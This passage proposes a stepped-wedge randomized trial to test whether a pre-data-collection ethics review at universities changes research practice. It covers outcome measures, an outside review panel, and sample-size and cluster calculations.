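A better study would assign a norm at random, as the ACM experiment did, and then examine people's work, as the ICLR study did. Suppose a group of universities agrees to introduce an ethics review like Stanford's, before researchers collect any data. The universities draw lots for when to start. None has the review for the first six months, and then a quarter of them start it every six months until all have it.

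Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. It compares each university with itself before and after the review begins. The universities still waiting their turn show what would have happened without the review, for instance if a new law or a scandal made everyone more careful. The design also suits institutions that would refuse to go without the review permanently.

To provide the comparison group that the ICLR study lacked, one outside panel would read every project plan from the first day and write down the main ethical concern it saw in each. The panel would send its comments immediately to researchers at universities with the review and keep its comments on the other projects sealed. If it saw a risk of serious harm, it would tell the researchers at once, and the study would report those projects separately.

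A year later, coders who don't know which researchers received comments would compare each plan with the finished work. The organisers should publish the main outcome before the study begins, so that they can't measure many outcomes and report only the one that improved. The main outcome could be the share of projects in which researchers changed their methods or procedures to address the concern, or dropped the project because of it. Since the organisers would have a list of every project from the start, they could count abandoned projects, which were missing from the ICLR results.

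The number of projects depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. The ICLR figure of 17% is a reasonable guess for researchers who get no early comments. If the review raised this to 27%, each group would need

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.17 and p₂ = 0.27, this gives 7.85 × (0.141 + 0.197) / 0.01, or about 266 projects per group and 532 in total. The 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 in the earlier formula, so the study would again have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

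That would be enough if projects were randomized individually. But projects at the same university tend to resemble each other, and the staggered start uses the data less efficiently. Under a formula for such designs that the statisticians Michael Hussey and James Hughes published in 2007, the study would need 29 universities, assuming ten projects per university every six months and a modest correlation of 0.05 between projects at the same university. Rounding up to 32 lets eight start on each date, for a total of 1,600 projects over two and a half years. Doubling the correlation hardly changes the number of universities needed, because the main comparison is within each university.

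This study would be large but possible. Stanford's review handled 41 proposals in its first year, so a big university could probably supply ten projects with an ethical concern every six months, while smaller ones would have to combine. To detect a smaller effect, such as a rise from 17% to 22%, the organisers would need more than 100 universities. They could use the first six months to measure the actual starting rate, then recalculate with that figure instead of 17%.

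A government that introduces compulsory review in some cities before others could do something similar by drawing lots for the order. Companies could do the same with their product teams, provided someone outside the company published the results.

Even 1,600 projects would be too few to measure serious harm directly. If one project in 500 led to a disaster, a study of that size would include about three, and chance could easily put them all in the same group. Researchers would have to study common, countable harms instead, such as a hiring model's rejections of qualified applicants. For rare disasters, they would have to measure whether projects used better methods, as a proxy for less harm, and test separately whether those methods work.
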